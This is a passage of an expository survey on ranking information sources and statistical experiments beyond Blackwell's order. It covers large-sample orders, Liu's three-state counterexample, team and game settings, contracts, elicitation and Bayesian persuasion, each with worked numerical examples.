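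At $t = 1$ the divergence is the limit of this expression, $\sum_s E_\theta(s) \log\big(E_\theta(s)/E_{\theta'}(s)\big)$, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each divergence measures how strongly the signals tend to favour the true state, and a higher $t$ gives more weight to rare but very informative signals. Divergences add up over independent runs, so $n$ runs have $n$ times the divergence of one.

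The theorem requires both experiments to be *bounded*, meaning that there is a limit to how strongly any signal can favour one state over the other. They must also form a *generic* pair, meaning that their strongest signals for each state differ in strength. Under these conditions, E is more informative than F in every sufficiently large sample exactly when $R_E^\theta(t) > R_F^\theta(t)$ for both states and all $t > 0$. Test A is not bounded, since it can reveal the state, but Mu and colleagues also prove a version that requires only the less informative experiment to be bounded.

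At $t \ge 1$, Test A's divergence is infinite and Test B's is finite. Between 0 and 1, a smaller sum in the formula means a higher divergence, and the sum is 0.5 for Test A and at least 0.6 for Test B. For a test with accuracy $p$, the lowest value of the sum is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which falls below 0.5 once $p$ exceeds about 93.3%. A 95% test is therefore incomparable with Test A no matter how many times one runs them both.

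The condition is necessary because each divergence increases with the experiment's value in a particular decision problem with infinitely many actions. If F had the higher divergence at some $t$, its divergence would stay higher after any number of runs, so F would always be better in that problem. To show that the condition is sufficient, Mu and colleagues use the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, which add up over runs. Large-deviation theory describes how fast the chance of an unusually high or low total shrinks as runs accumulate. If E's divergences are all higher, these rates favour E at every threshold at once.

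The generic-pair condition cannot be dropped. Mu and colleagues take a pair that is ranked in large samples and give both experiments the same rare extra signal, which favours one state by 100 to 1. If the signal is rare enough, the divergences keep their order, but the ranking fails at every sample size. Someone who acts only when the odds exceed $100^{n-1}$ to 1 needs at least $n - 1$ of the $n$ signals to be the extra one. Their payoff then depends on what the remaining signal can be, and for that single signal the experiment with lower divergences does better.

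The lowest ratio of the divergences, over all $t$ and both states, is the number of runs of F that each run of E can replace in large samples. For Test A against Test B, this ratio is $\log 0.5 / \log 0.6$, or about 1.36. No number of runs of Test B can replace Test A, because Test B never reveals the state for certain.

 

In 2002, Giuseppe Moscarini and Lones Smith proposed a less demanding order for large samples. It requires E to be better than F in every problem with finitely many actions once the sample is large enough, but how large may depend on the problem. The order compares a single number for each source, the minimum over $t$ between 0 and 1 of the sum in the formula, so it ranks almost every pair. A lower number is better, so the 95% test (0.44) ranks above Test A (0.5). For any fixed penalty in the act-or-abstain problem, the 95% test is better once the sample is large enough,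 but at every sample size Test A is better for some higher penalty.

### Liu's counterexample for three states

Mu and colleagues conjectured that a similar condition works for any number of states. With three states, it compares sums of the form $\sum_s E_0(s)^{a} E_1(s)^{b} E_2(s)^{c}$, where the exponents add up to 1, along with the Kullback–Leibler divergence for every pair of states. They proved that the condition is necessary for generic pairs of bounded experiments. In September 2026, Liu showed that it is not sufficient, using two experiments with two signals each:

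| State | E: first signal | E: second signal | F: first signal | F: second signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 1/5 | 11/15 | 4/15 |

E passes every comparison in the conjecture, but no sample size makes it more informative than F. The proof uses the likelihood ratios of states 1 and 2 relative to state 0. If F were a garbling of E, each pair of ratios from F would be a weighted average of pairs from E, for the same reason that garbling averages posteriors.

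1. After $n$ runs of E with $m$ second signals, the two ratios are $8^m 2^{n-m}/5^n$ and $2^m 8^{n-m}/5^n$. Their product is $(16/25)^n$, whatever $m$ is, so all of E's points lie on one hyperbola.

2. If all $n$ runs of F give the second signal, the ratios are $(6/5)^n$ and $(8/15)^n$. Their product is also $(16/25)^n$, so this point lies on the same hyperbola.

3. The hyperbola is strictly convex, so an average of different points on it lies above it. F's point can be an average of E's points only if it coincides with one of them.

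4. That would require $6^n = 8^m 2^{n-m}$. The right-hand side is a power of 2, while $6^n$ is divisible by 3, so the two are never equal.

Liu also gives a decision problem in which a single run of F is better than a single run of E. The states are equally likely, one action pays 2 in state 0, and the other pays 1 in states 1 and 2. E is worth 2/3, no more than no information, and F is worth 32/45, or about 0.71. Liu does not calculate how large F's advantage is in large samples. It could be tiny, because the proof relies on a single result of F whose probability shrinks exponentially.

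Farooq, Fritz and colleagues (2023), in *Matrix majorization in large samples*, had already proved a variant of the conjecture, with a slightly stronger condition, for finite experiments in which every signal is possible in every state. Their version also requires strict inequalities for certain limits of the sums. One of these limits is the largest value of $E_0(s)/\sqrt{E_1(s)E_2(s)}$ over the signals, which is 5/4 for both of Liu's experiments. The generic-pair condition doesn't detect this tie because it involves only two states at a time. Farooq and colleagues also show that the inequalities must hold at least weakly whenever one experiment is more informative in large samples, so only ties remain unsettled. *Multivariate majorization of continuous statistical experiments* (Haapasalo, 2026) extends the result to continuous signals. *Asymptotically Lossless Exact and Pivotal E-Values*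 (He and Cheng, 2026) uses the finite version to show that a large sample can be garbled into a two-signal experiment with the properties needed to settle a question about hypothesis tests.

### Ranking more pairs by asking for less

Considering fewer decision problems is another way to rank more pairs. In 1953, Blackwell considered only problems with at most $k$ actions. One experiment is at least as good as another in all of these exactly when it can be garbled to reproduce every version of the other that has been reduced to $k$ signals. Each version may need a different garbling, so there need not be a single garbling that reproduces the full experiment. This restriction ranks no additional pairs if the worse experiment has $k$ signals or fewer, or if there are only two states, where two-action problems already determine the full order. Tests A and B therefore remain incomparable.

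Lehmann's order, from 1988, assumes that the states have a natural order and that higher states call for higher actions, as when a firm invests more because it expects stronger demand. The experiments must also have the *monotone likelihood ratio* property, meaning that higher signals are relatively more likely in higher states. In each state, Lehmann's criterion, *accuracy*, matches each signal of the worse experiment with the signal at the same percentile of the better one. The matched signal must rise with the state, so the matching can depend on the state, unlike a garbling. Accuracy can rank some pairs of measurements with uniformly distributed errors that Blackwell's order leaves unranked.

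Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022), in *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems*, work out what this gains when there are three states and the better experiment has two signals. If that experiment has the monotone likelihood ratio property, the segment between its posteriors widens into a four-sided region, and the experiment beats any other whose posteriors all lie in that region. In Blackwell's fragile example, the experiment with chances 0, 0.5 and 1 then beats one with chances 0.25, $m$ and 0.75 for any $m$ from 0.375 to 0.625, because the bet on the middle state is not a monotone problem and no longer counts. If the better experiment lacks the property, the order is no easier to satisfy than Blackwell's. In their example, a firm does best under a centrist parliament, next best under a right-wing one and worst under a left-wing one. A poll that sorts voters from left to right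 lacks the property when the states are in the firm's order. Accuracy can't rank Tests A and B either, since the guessing and act-or-abstain problems are both monotone.

*Prior-Free Blackwell* (Rosenthal, 2025) instead changes the decision maker to one who has no prior and sees the whole distribution of signals across a population, not a single signal. They choose the action with the best worst-case payoff over all the distributions of states that could have produced what they saw. For example, they might choose a treatment for everyone from data that record each person's outcome only under the treatment that person received. E is at least as good as F for all such decision makers exactly when $EM = F$ for some table $M$, which may now have negative entries.

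Under this order, Tests A, B and C are all equally good. If a share $x$ of the population is in the good state, the share of "good" results is $0.5x$ with Test A, $0.1 + 0.8x$ with Test B and $0.3 + 0.4x$ with Test C, and $x$ can be calculated exactly from any of these shares. The table that turns Test C into Test B has entries of 1.5 and −0.5, which cannot be probabilities, so no random device could apply it to a single result. The order ranks more pairs than Blackwell's because it ignores sampling error, so it treats a test that is right 90% of the time as no better than one that is right 70% of the time.

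## Teams, games, contracts and persuasion

So far, one person has received the signal and made the decision. But in economics, information often passes through organizations and reaches people with different aims. Jacob Marschak, Koichi Miyasawa and Roy Radner brought Blackwell's order into economics in the 1960s and early 1970s. Marschak and Miyasawa used it to compare information systems by their economic value. Marschak and Radner developed the theory of *teams*, groups whose members see different signals and act separately but share a single payoff.

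### Detail and delay

A source is noiseless if each state always produces the same signal. Such a source sorts the states into groups and reveals which group contains the true one. It is *finer* than another if each of its groups lies inside one of the other's groups. As Marschak explains, one noiseless source is more informative than another exactly when it is finer (or identical). Merging signals of the finer source produces the coarser one. Conversely, a garbling that turns one noiseless source into another can only merge or rename signals, because any randomness would make the resulting source noisy.

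Whether a finer but slower source is better than a coarser, faster one can depend on the decision. Suppose demand for a product has four equally likely levels. From one year to the next, it stays the same with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other levels with probability 0.1. A detailed survey gives last year's exact level, while a quick survey shows only whether this year's level is in the top or bottom half. Someone who has to name this year's exact level is right 70% of the time with the detailed survey and 50% with the quick one. Someone who only has to name the correct half is right 80% of the time with the detailed survey and always with the quick one. Each survey is better for one of these tasks, so the two are incomparable. Marschak makes the same point about a detailed survey that is two years old and a rougher one taken today.

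If both surveys give exact levels, the more recent one is at least as good for any decision about current demand. Each year's level depends only on the previous year's, so the older survey is a garbling of the newer one. Marschak proves this for any such process, and gives restaurant menus as an exception. Menus follow a weekly cycle, so someone deciding where to eat on Sunday learns more from the previous Sunday's menu than from Friday's.

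### Why teams need a stricter condition

A lone decision maker can imitate any garbling of their own signal, but a team may be unable to do this because no member sees all the signals. A garbling that uses everyone's signals at once can coordinate the members in ways they could not manage by themselves.

In 2010, Ehud Lehrer, Dinah Rosenberg and Eran Shmaya found when one *information structure* is at least as good as another in every *common-interest game*, a game where all players have the same payoff. An information structure gives the probability of every combination of private signals in each state. The first structure is at least as good as the second exactly when the players can produce the second from the first by each garbling only their own signal. In doing so, they may use shared randomness, such as a coin toss that they all see and that is independent of the state and their signals.

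Shared randomness, such as a coin toss that all the members see, never raises a team's best payoff. For each outcome of the toss, the members follow some set of separate rules, and they could have agreed on the best set in advance. The condition includes shared randomness because the separating hyperplane argument behind Blackwell's theorem requires a convex set of feasible plans. Without shared randomness, the set of plans that a team can produce with separate rules may not be convex.

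An example with two random bits shows why the garbling has to be separate. One player sees a fair random bit $s$ and chooses $a$, and the other sees an independent fair bit $t$ and chooses $b$. All four numbers are 0 or 1, and the team earns

$$(-1)^{a+b+st}$$

The players earn 1 if they make the same choice, unless both bits are 1, in which case they must choose differently to earn it. Otherwise they lose 1. If both always choose 0, they are right in three of the four equally likely cases, so they earn 1/2 on average.

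No pair of rules does better. Each player's choice for each bit appears in two of the four cases, so the sum of $a + b$ over all four is even. To be right every time, the players would need $a + b$ to be even in three cases and odd in the fourth, which would make the sum odd. They must therefore be wrong in at least one case.

Now suppose that a mediator sees both bits and tosses a fair coin. The mediator tells one player the result and tells the other player the same result, unless both bits are 1, in which case the other player hears the opposite. If each player chooses the result they are told, the players always earn 1. Each player's new signal is a fair coin toss that reveals nothing about the bits, and someone who saw both new signals would learn only whether both bits are 1. The team earns twice as much as before, even though each player alone has less information in Blackwell's order,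 and so does an observer who sees both signals.

Public signals do not have this problem. *Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) shows that garbling a public signal never raises the highest equilibrium payoff in a common-interest game. (In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own behaviour.) For each original signal, the players can agree in advance on whichever garbled signal would serve them best and act as if they had seen it. This way, they don't each have to garble the signal privately, which would give them different results and make them lose coordination.

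### Public news that hurts everyone

When interests conflict, even a public signal can do harm. Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that news can make everyone worse off if it arrives before they have insured each other. Suppose one of two people will have an income of 100 and the other 0, with equal odds, and each person's utility is the square root of their income. If they agree beforehand to share equally, each gets 50 for certain, a utility of 7.07. If they learn who will be rich before making a deal, the rich one has no reason to share, so each faces an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, an expected utility of 5.

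Imperfect news does less damage. After a public test, someone who now has a probability $q$ of being rich can still trade this chance at fair odds for a certain income of $100q$. Let the two states be the two possible answers to who will be rich. Each person's expected utility before the test is then:

| Public test before the deal | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| None | 7.07 |
| Test C | 6.92 |
| Test B | 6.32 |
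| Test A | 6.04 |
| A test that always reveals the state | 5.00 |

This reverses Blackwell's order. Utility after the trade is $10\sqrt{q}$, a concave function of the posterior, so spreading out the posteriors lowers average utility. Free information never hurts a lone decision maker, but here it removes a trade that both people wanted. They could avoid the loss by signing the deal before the test.

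A version of Blackwell's order holds in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Marcin Pęski showed in 2008 that one information structure is at least as good as another for a given player in every such game exactly when some garbling of that player's signals in the first structure produces the same structure as some garbling of the opponent's signals in the second. The condition is sufficient because, in a zero-sum game, garbling a player's own signals never helps that player and garbling the opponent's signals never hurts that player.

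### Comparing public sources in every game

Lagziel and colleagues compare public sources, such as forecasters or rating agencies, in games, holding the players' private information fixed. Each source knows which group of states contains the true one and can publish any signal, random or not, whose probabilities depend only on that group. One source *dominates* another if, in every game, it can match any signal the other might publish with one that leads to exactly the same set of equilibrium outcomes. The sets must be identical because a source can't control which equilibrium the players reach, and any extra ones might be bad.

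In Lagziel and colleagues' main example, two banks have to renew their short-term funding today or tomorrow. There are four equally likely states. Funding is expensive today in states n1 and n2, and tomorrow in s1 and s2. The two public sources are a detailed reading of a central bank announcement and a rough market survey.

| | Groups of states it can tell apart |
|---|---|
| Bank 1 | {n1, s2}, {n2, s1} |
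| Bank 2 | {n1}, {s1}, {n2, s2} |
| Detailed reading | {n1, s1}, {n2}, {s2} |
| Market survey | {n1, n2}, {s1, s2} |

If both banks know which day is cheap, both choose it and each earns $10 million. If Bank 1 knows and Bank 2 considers both days equally likely, there is an equilibrium in which Bank 1 chooses the cheap day and Bank 2 tosses a coin. Bank 1 then expects $17.5 million and Bank 2 expects $4.5 million. Without random signals, the survey can only reveal the cheap day to both banks or reveal nothing. The detailed reading can do either, or disclose only whether the state's number is 1 or 2. That disclosure fully informs Bank 1 but gives Bank 2 no information, so the unequal outcome is possible in n2 and s2. For a lone decision maker in either bank's position, the two sources would be equally good, because both can reveal the state.

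If the sources can't use random signals, one dominates another exactly when it can always leave every player with the same information as the other would, counting what the players already know. The detailed reading meets this condition, so it dominates the survey even though it is not finer. With random signals the condition is stricter, and neither source dominates the other.

The rule for random signals depends on *common knowledge components*. A component is a smallest set of states that the players can all be sure they are in, with everyone sure that the others are sure, and so on. In the bank example, all four states form one component. When there is only one component, a source dominates another exactly when it is at least as fine. To prove that a source cannot dominate unless it is at least as fine, Lagziel and colleagues construct a game in which the players announce their signals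 and posteriors. The players reach the highest total payoff only if their posteriors match those the other source would produce.

With several components, being at least as fine within each one is not always enough. In one example, four states are equally likely. One player can't tell 1 from 2, the other can't tell 3 from 4, and each can tell all other pairs apart, so the components are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Source X has the groups {1, 4} and {2, 3}, and Source Y has {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Within each component, both sources reveal the exact state.

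Suppose that Source Y sends a vague signal with probability 0.5 in states 1 and 3 and with probability 0.75 in states 2 and 4, and otherwise discloses its group, which reveals the state. After the vague signal, the unsure player assigns a probability of 60% to state 2 in one component, or to state 4 in the other. To produce the same belief about state 2, Source X must send a signal 1.5 times as likely in state 2 as in state 1. But Source X doesn't distinguish state 2 from state 3 or state 1 from state 4, so this signal is also 1.5 times as likely in state 3 as in state 4. It would give state 3 a probability of 60%, a belief that Source Y never produces.

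Lagziel and colleagues call the path that causes this an *information loop*. It leaves a component from one state and returns through another, crossing between components through a source's groups. If the stronger source has no loops, being at least as fine as the weaker one within each component is enough. This is also enough if the stronger source has loops but can't distinguish the states where each loop enters and leaves each component. For other loops, when there are exactly two components, the weaker source must have matching loops, so that it is similarly restricted. For more than two components, Lagziel and colleagues give necessary conditions but no complete rule.

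### Paying for effort

Blackwell's order also applies to contracts when an employer can't observe a worker's effort and pays according to a signal about it. The "state" is then the effort, which the worker chooses. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed in 1983 that a more informative signal never raises the cost of getting a risk-averse worker to make a given effort.

To prove this, suppose that F is a garbling of E and the employer has a contract based on F. Each signal of E, once garbled, leads to a random wage under this contract. An employer who observes E can instead pay a fixed wage for each signal, set to give the worker the same expected utility as the random one. The worker's expected utility from each level of effort stays the same, so the incentives do too. If the worker is risk-averse, the fixed wage is lower than the average of the random one, so the employer saves money.

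For example, suppose that a worker's utility is the square root of the wage, minus 2 if they work hard, and that they could get a utility of 8 elsewhere. If the employer could see the effort, a wage of 100 would be enough. Let "good" mean hard work and "bad" mean slacking. The cheapest contracts that make hard work worthwhile are:

| | Wage after "good" | Wage after "bad" | Wage after blank | Expected wage |
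|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 100 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| Test B | 105.06 | 60.06 | – | 100.56 |
| Test C | 132.25 | 42.25 | – | 105.25 |

Test A never returns "bad" for someone who works hard, so the threat of a low wage exposes them to no risk and costs the employer nothing. With Test C, the wage gap has to be much larger than with Test B, and the employer has to compensate the worker for the extra risk.

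Employers can also rank some pairs of signals that Blackwell's order leaves unranked. Son Ku Kim showed in 1995 that, under standard technical assumptions, they can do this by comparing likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly the probability of each signal result responds to a change in effort. One signal is better than another if, at the effort the employer wants, its likelihood ratios are a mean-preserving spread of the other's.

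### Paying for honest reports

Noise is expensive in these contracts because the worker dislikes risk. In *Elicitability*, Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023) study an analyst who cares only about the expected payment. The analyst has studied an unknown quantity and could fake the results. The client can't check the study, but has independent data and can make the payment depend on both the analyst's report and that data.

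In their example, a drug company reports what share of patients a drug helps, and a regulator tries the drug on one random patient. The result $x$ is 1 if the drug works and 0 if it doesn't. If the company reports a share $\mu$ and receives $1 - (\mu - x)^2$, it does best by reporting the mean of its beliefs about that share. Testing one patient is not enough to reward honesty about anything else. Testing two also lets the regulator reward an honest report of the variance of those beliefs, but no finite number of patients is enough for their median or most likely value.

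Other kinds of data can allow the client to elicit more. If tanks carry serial numbers from 1 up to an unknown total, one randomly chosen number is enough to elicit the analyst's entire belief about the total. Suppose a payment is 1 if the number is at most $m$, $-m$ if it is $m+1$, and 0 if it is higher. The payment averages 1 if the total is at most $m$. If the total is larger, it averages 0, because the $m$ lower numbers and the one penalty cancel out. Its expected value is therefore the probability that the total is at most $m$. The client can reward honesty about these probabilities for every $m$ at once.

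When the data have finitely many possible outcomes, E can elicit everything that F can exactly when $EM = F$ for some table $M$ that may have negative entries. Rosenthal's order for decision makers without priors has the same condition, so Tests A, B and C are again equally good. For example, paying 10 after a "good" from Test B and nothing after a "bad" gives an expected payment of 9 in the good state and 1 in the bad state. Paying 15 after a "good" from Test C and charging 5 after a "bad" gives the same expected payments.

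This may be impractical if the analyst can't be made to pay. When payments can't be negative, Azrieli and colleagues show that E can replace F without changing any expected payment exactly when $M$ has no negative entries. The rows of $M$ still don't have to sum to 1, so this order ranks more pairs than Blackwell's. Test A can replace Test B by paying 18 after "good", 2 after "bad" and nothing after a blank. Test B can't always replace Test A, and Test C can't always replace Test B, so the three tests now have a strict ranking.

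### Choosing what someone else learns

In *Bayesian persuasion*, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011, a sender chooses the experiment and a receiver chooses the action. The sender commits to the experiment in advance and can't hide or alter the result. Suppose the receiver faces the guessing problem, but the prior probability of the good state is 0.3. The sender wants the receiver to guess "good" whatever the true state is, and the receiver guesses "good" when the two states are equally likely.

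| Experiment | Chance that the receiver guesses "good" | Receiver's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.70 |
| Test A | 15% | 0.85 |
| Test B | 34% | 0.90 |
| Test C | 42% | 0.70 |
| The sender's best experiment | 60% | 0.70 |
| A test that always reveals the state | 30% | 1.00 |

The sender's best experiment always returns "good" in the good state and returns "good" three times out of seven in the bad state. A "good" result raises the probability of the good state to exactly 0.5, just enough to change the guess. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same numbers for a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant and a judge who decides whether to convict.

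A more informative experiment never hurts the receiver, because the receiver's best expected payoff is a convex function of the posterior. The sender's payoff is 0 for posteriors below 0.5 and 1 for posteriors of 0.5 or more. The sender therefore prefers Test B to no test, but prefers Test C to Test B, even though Test C is a garbling of Test B. The sender can choose any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, so the sender's best expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the sender's payoff function. That curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a posterior of 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5, then stays at 1. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

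A similar step is central to Kirk's (2026) argument in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*. Kirk assumes that a system can collapse permanently and that people's behaviour changes abruptly at some threshold belief. The risk of immediate collapse is zero on one side of the threshold and at least some fixed amount on the other. Kirk concludes that full transparency minimizes the chance of survival.

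The conclusion holds only if the prior is on the safe side of the survival threshold. Suppose the system survives if the posterior probability of the good state is at least 0.5 and collapses otherwise. With a prior of 0.7, it is certain to survive without news, but with Test B it collapses 34% of the time. With a prior of 0.3, it is certain to collapse without news, but with Test B it survives 34% of the time. Kirk's proof treats the chance of survival as concave on both sides of the threshold, but a step function is not concave in this way.

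Kirk's worked example also contains an error. Two investors receive noisy signals about a project, which fails if either withdraws. Kirk calculates that, in the good state, the chance of failure approaches 1 as the noise disappears. But Kirk's formula gives a limit of 0, because the signals become accurate and neither investor withdraws by mistake.

In another of Kirk's examples, a colonial power decides how much to extract from a colony and how precisely to monitor unrest, while the colony does not act strategically. Kirk argues that the power should keep its own information vague. But the power is a lone decision maker, so better monitoring can't lower the best expected revenue it can achieve, though it might lead the power to accept a higher risk of revolt in return for more revenue.
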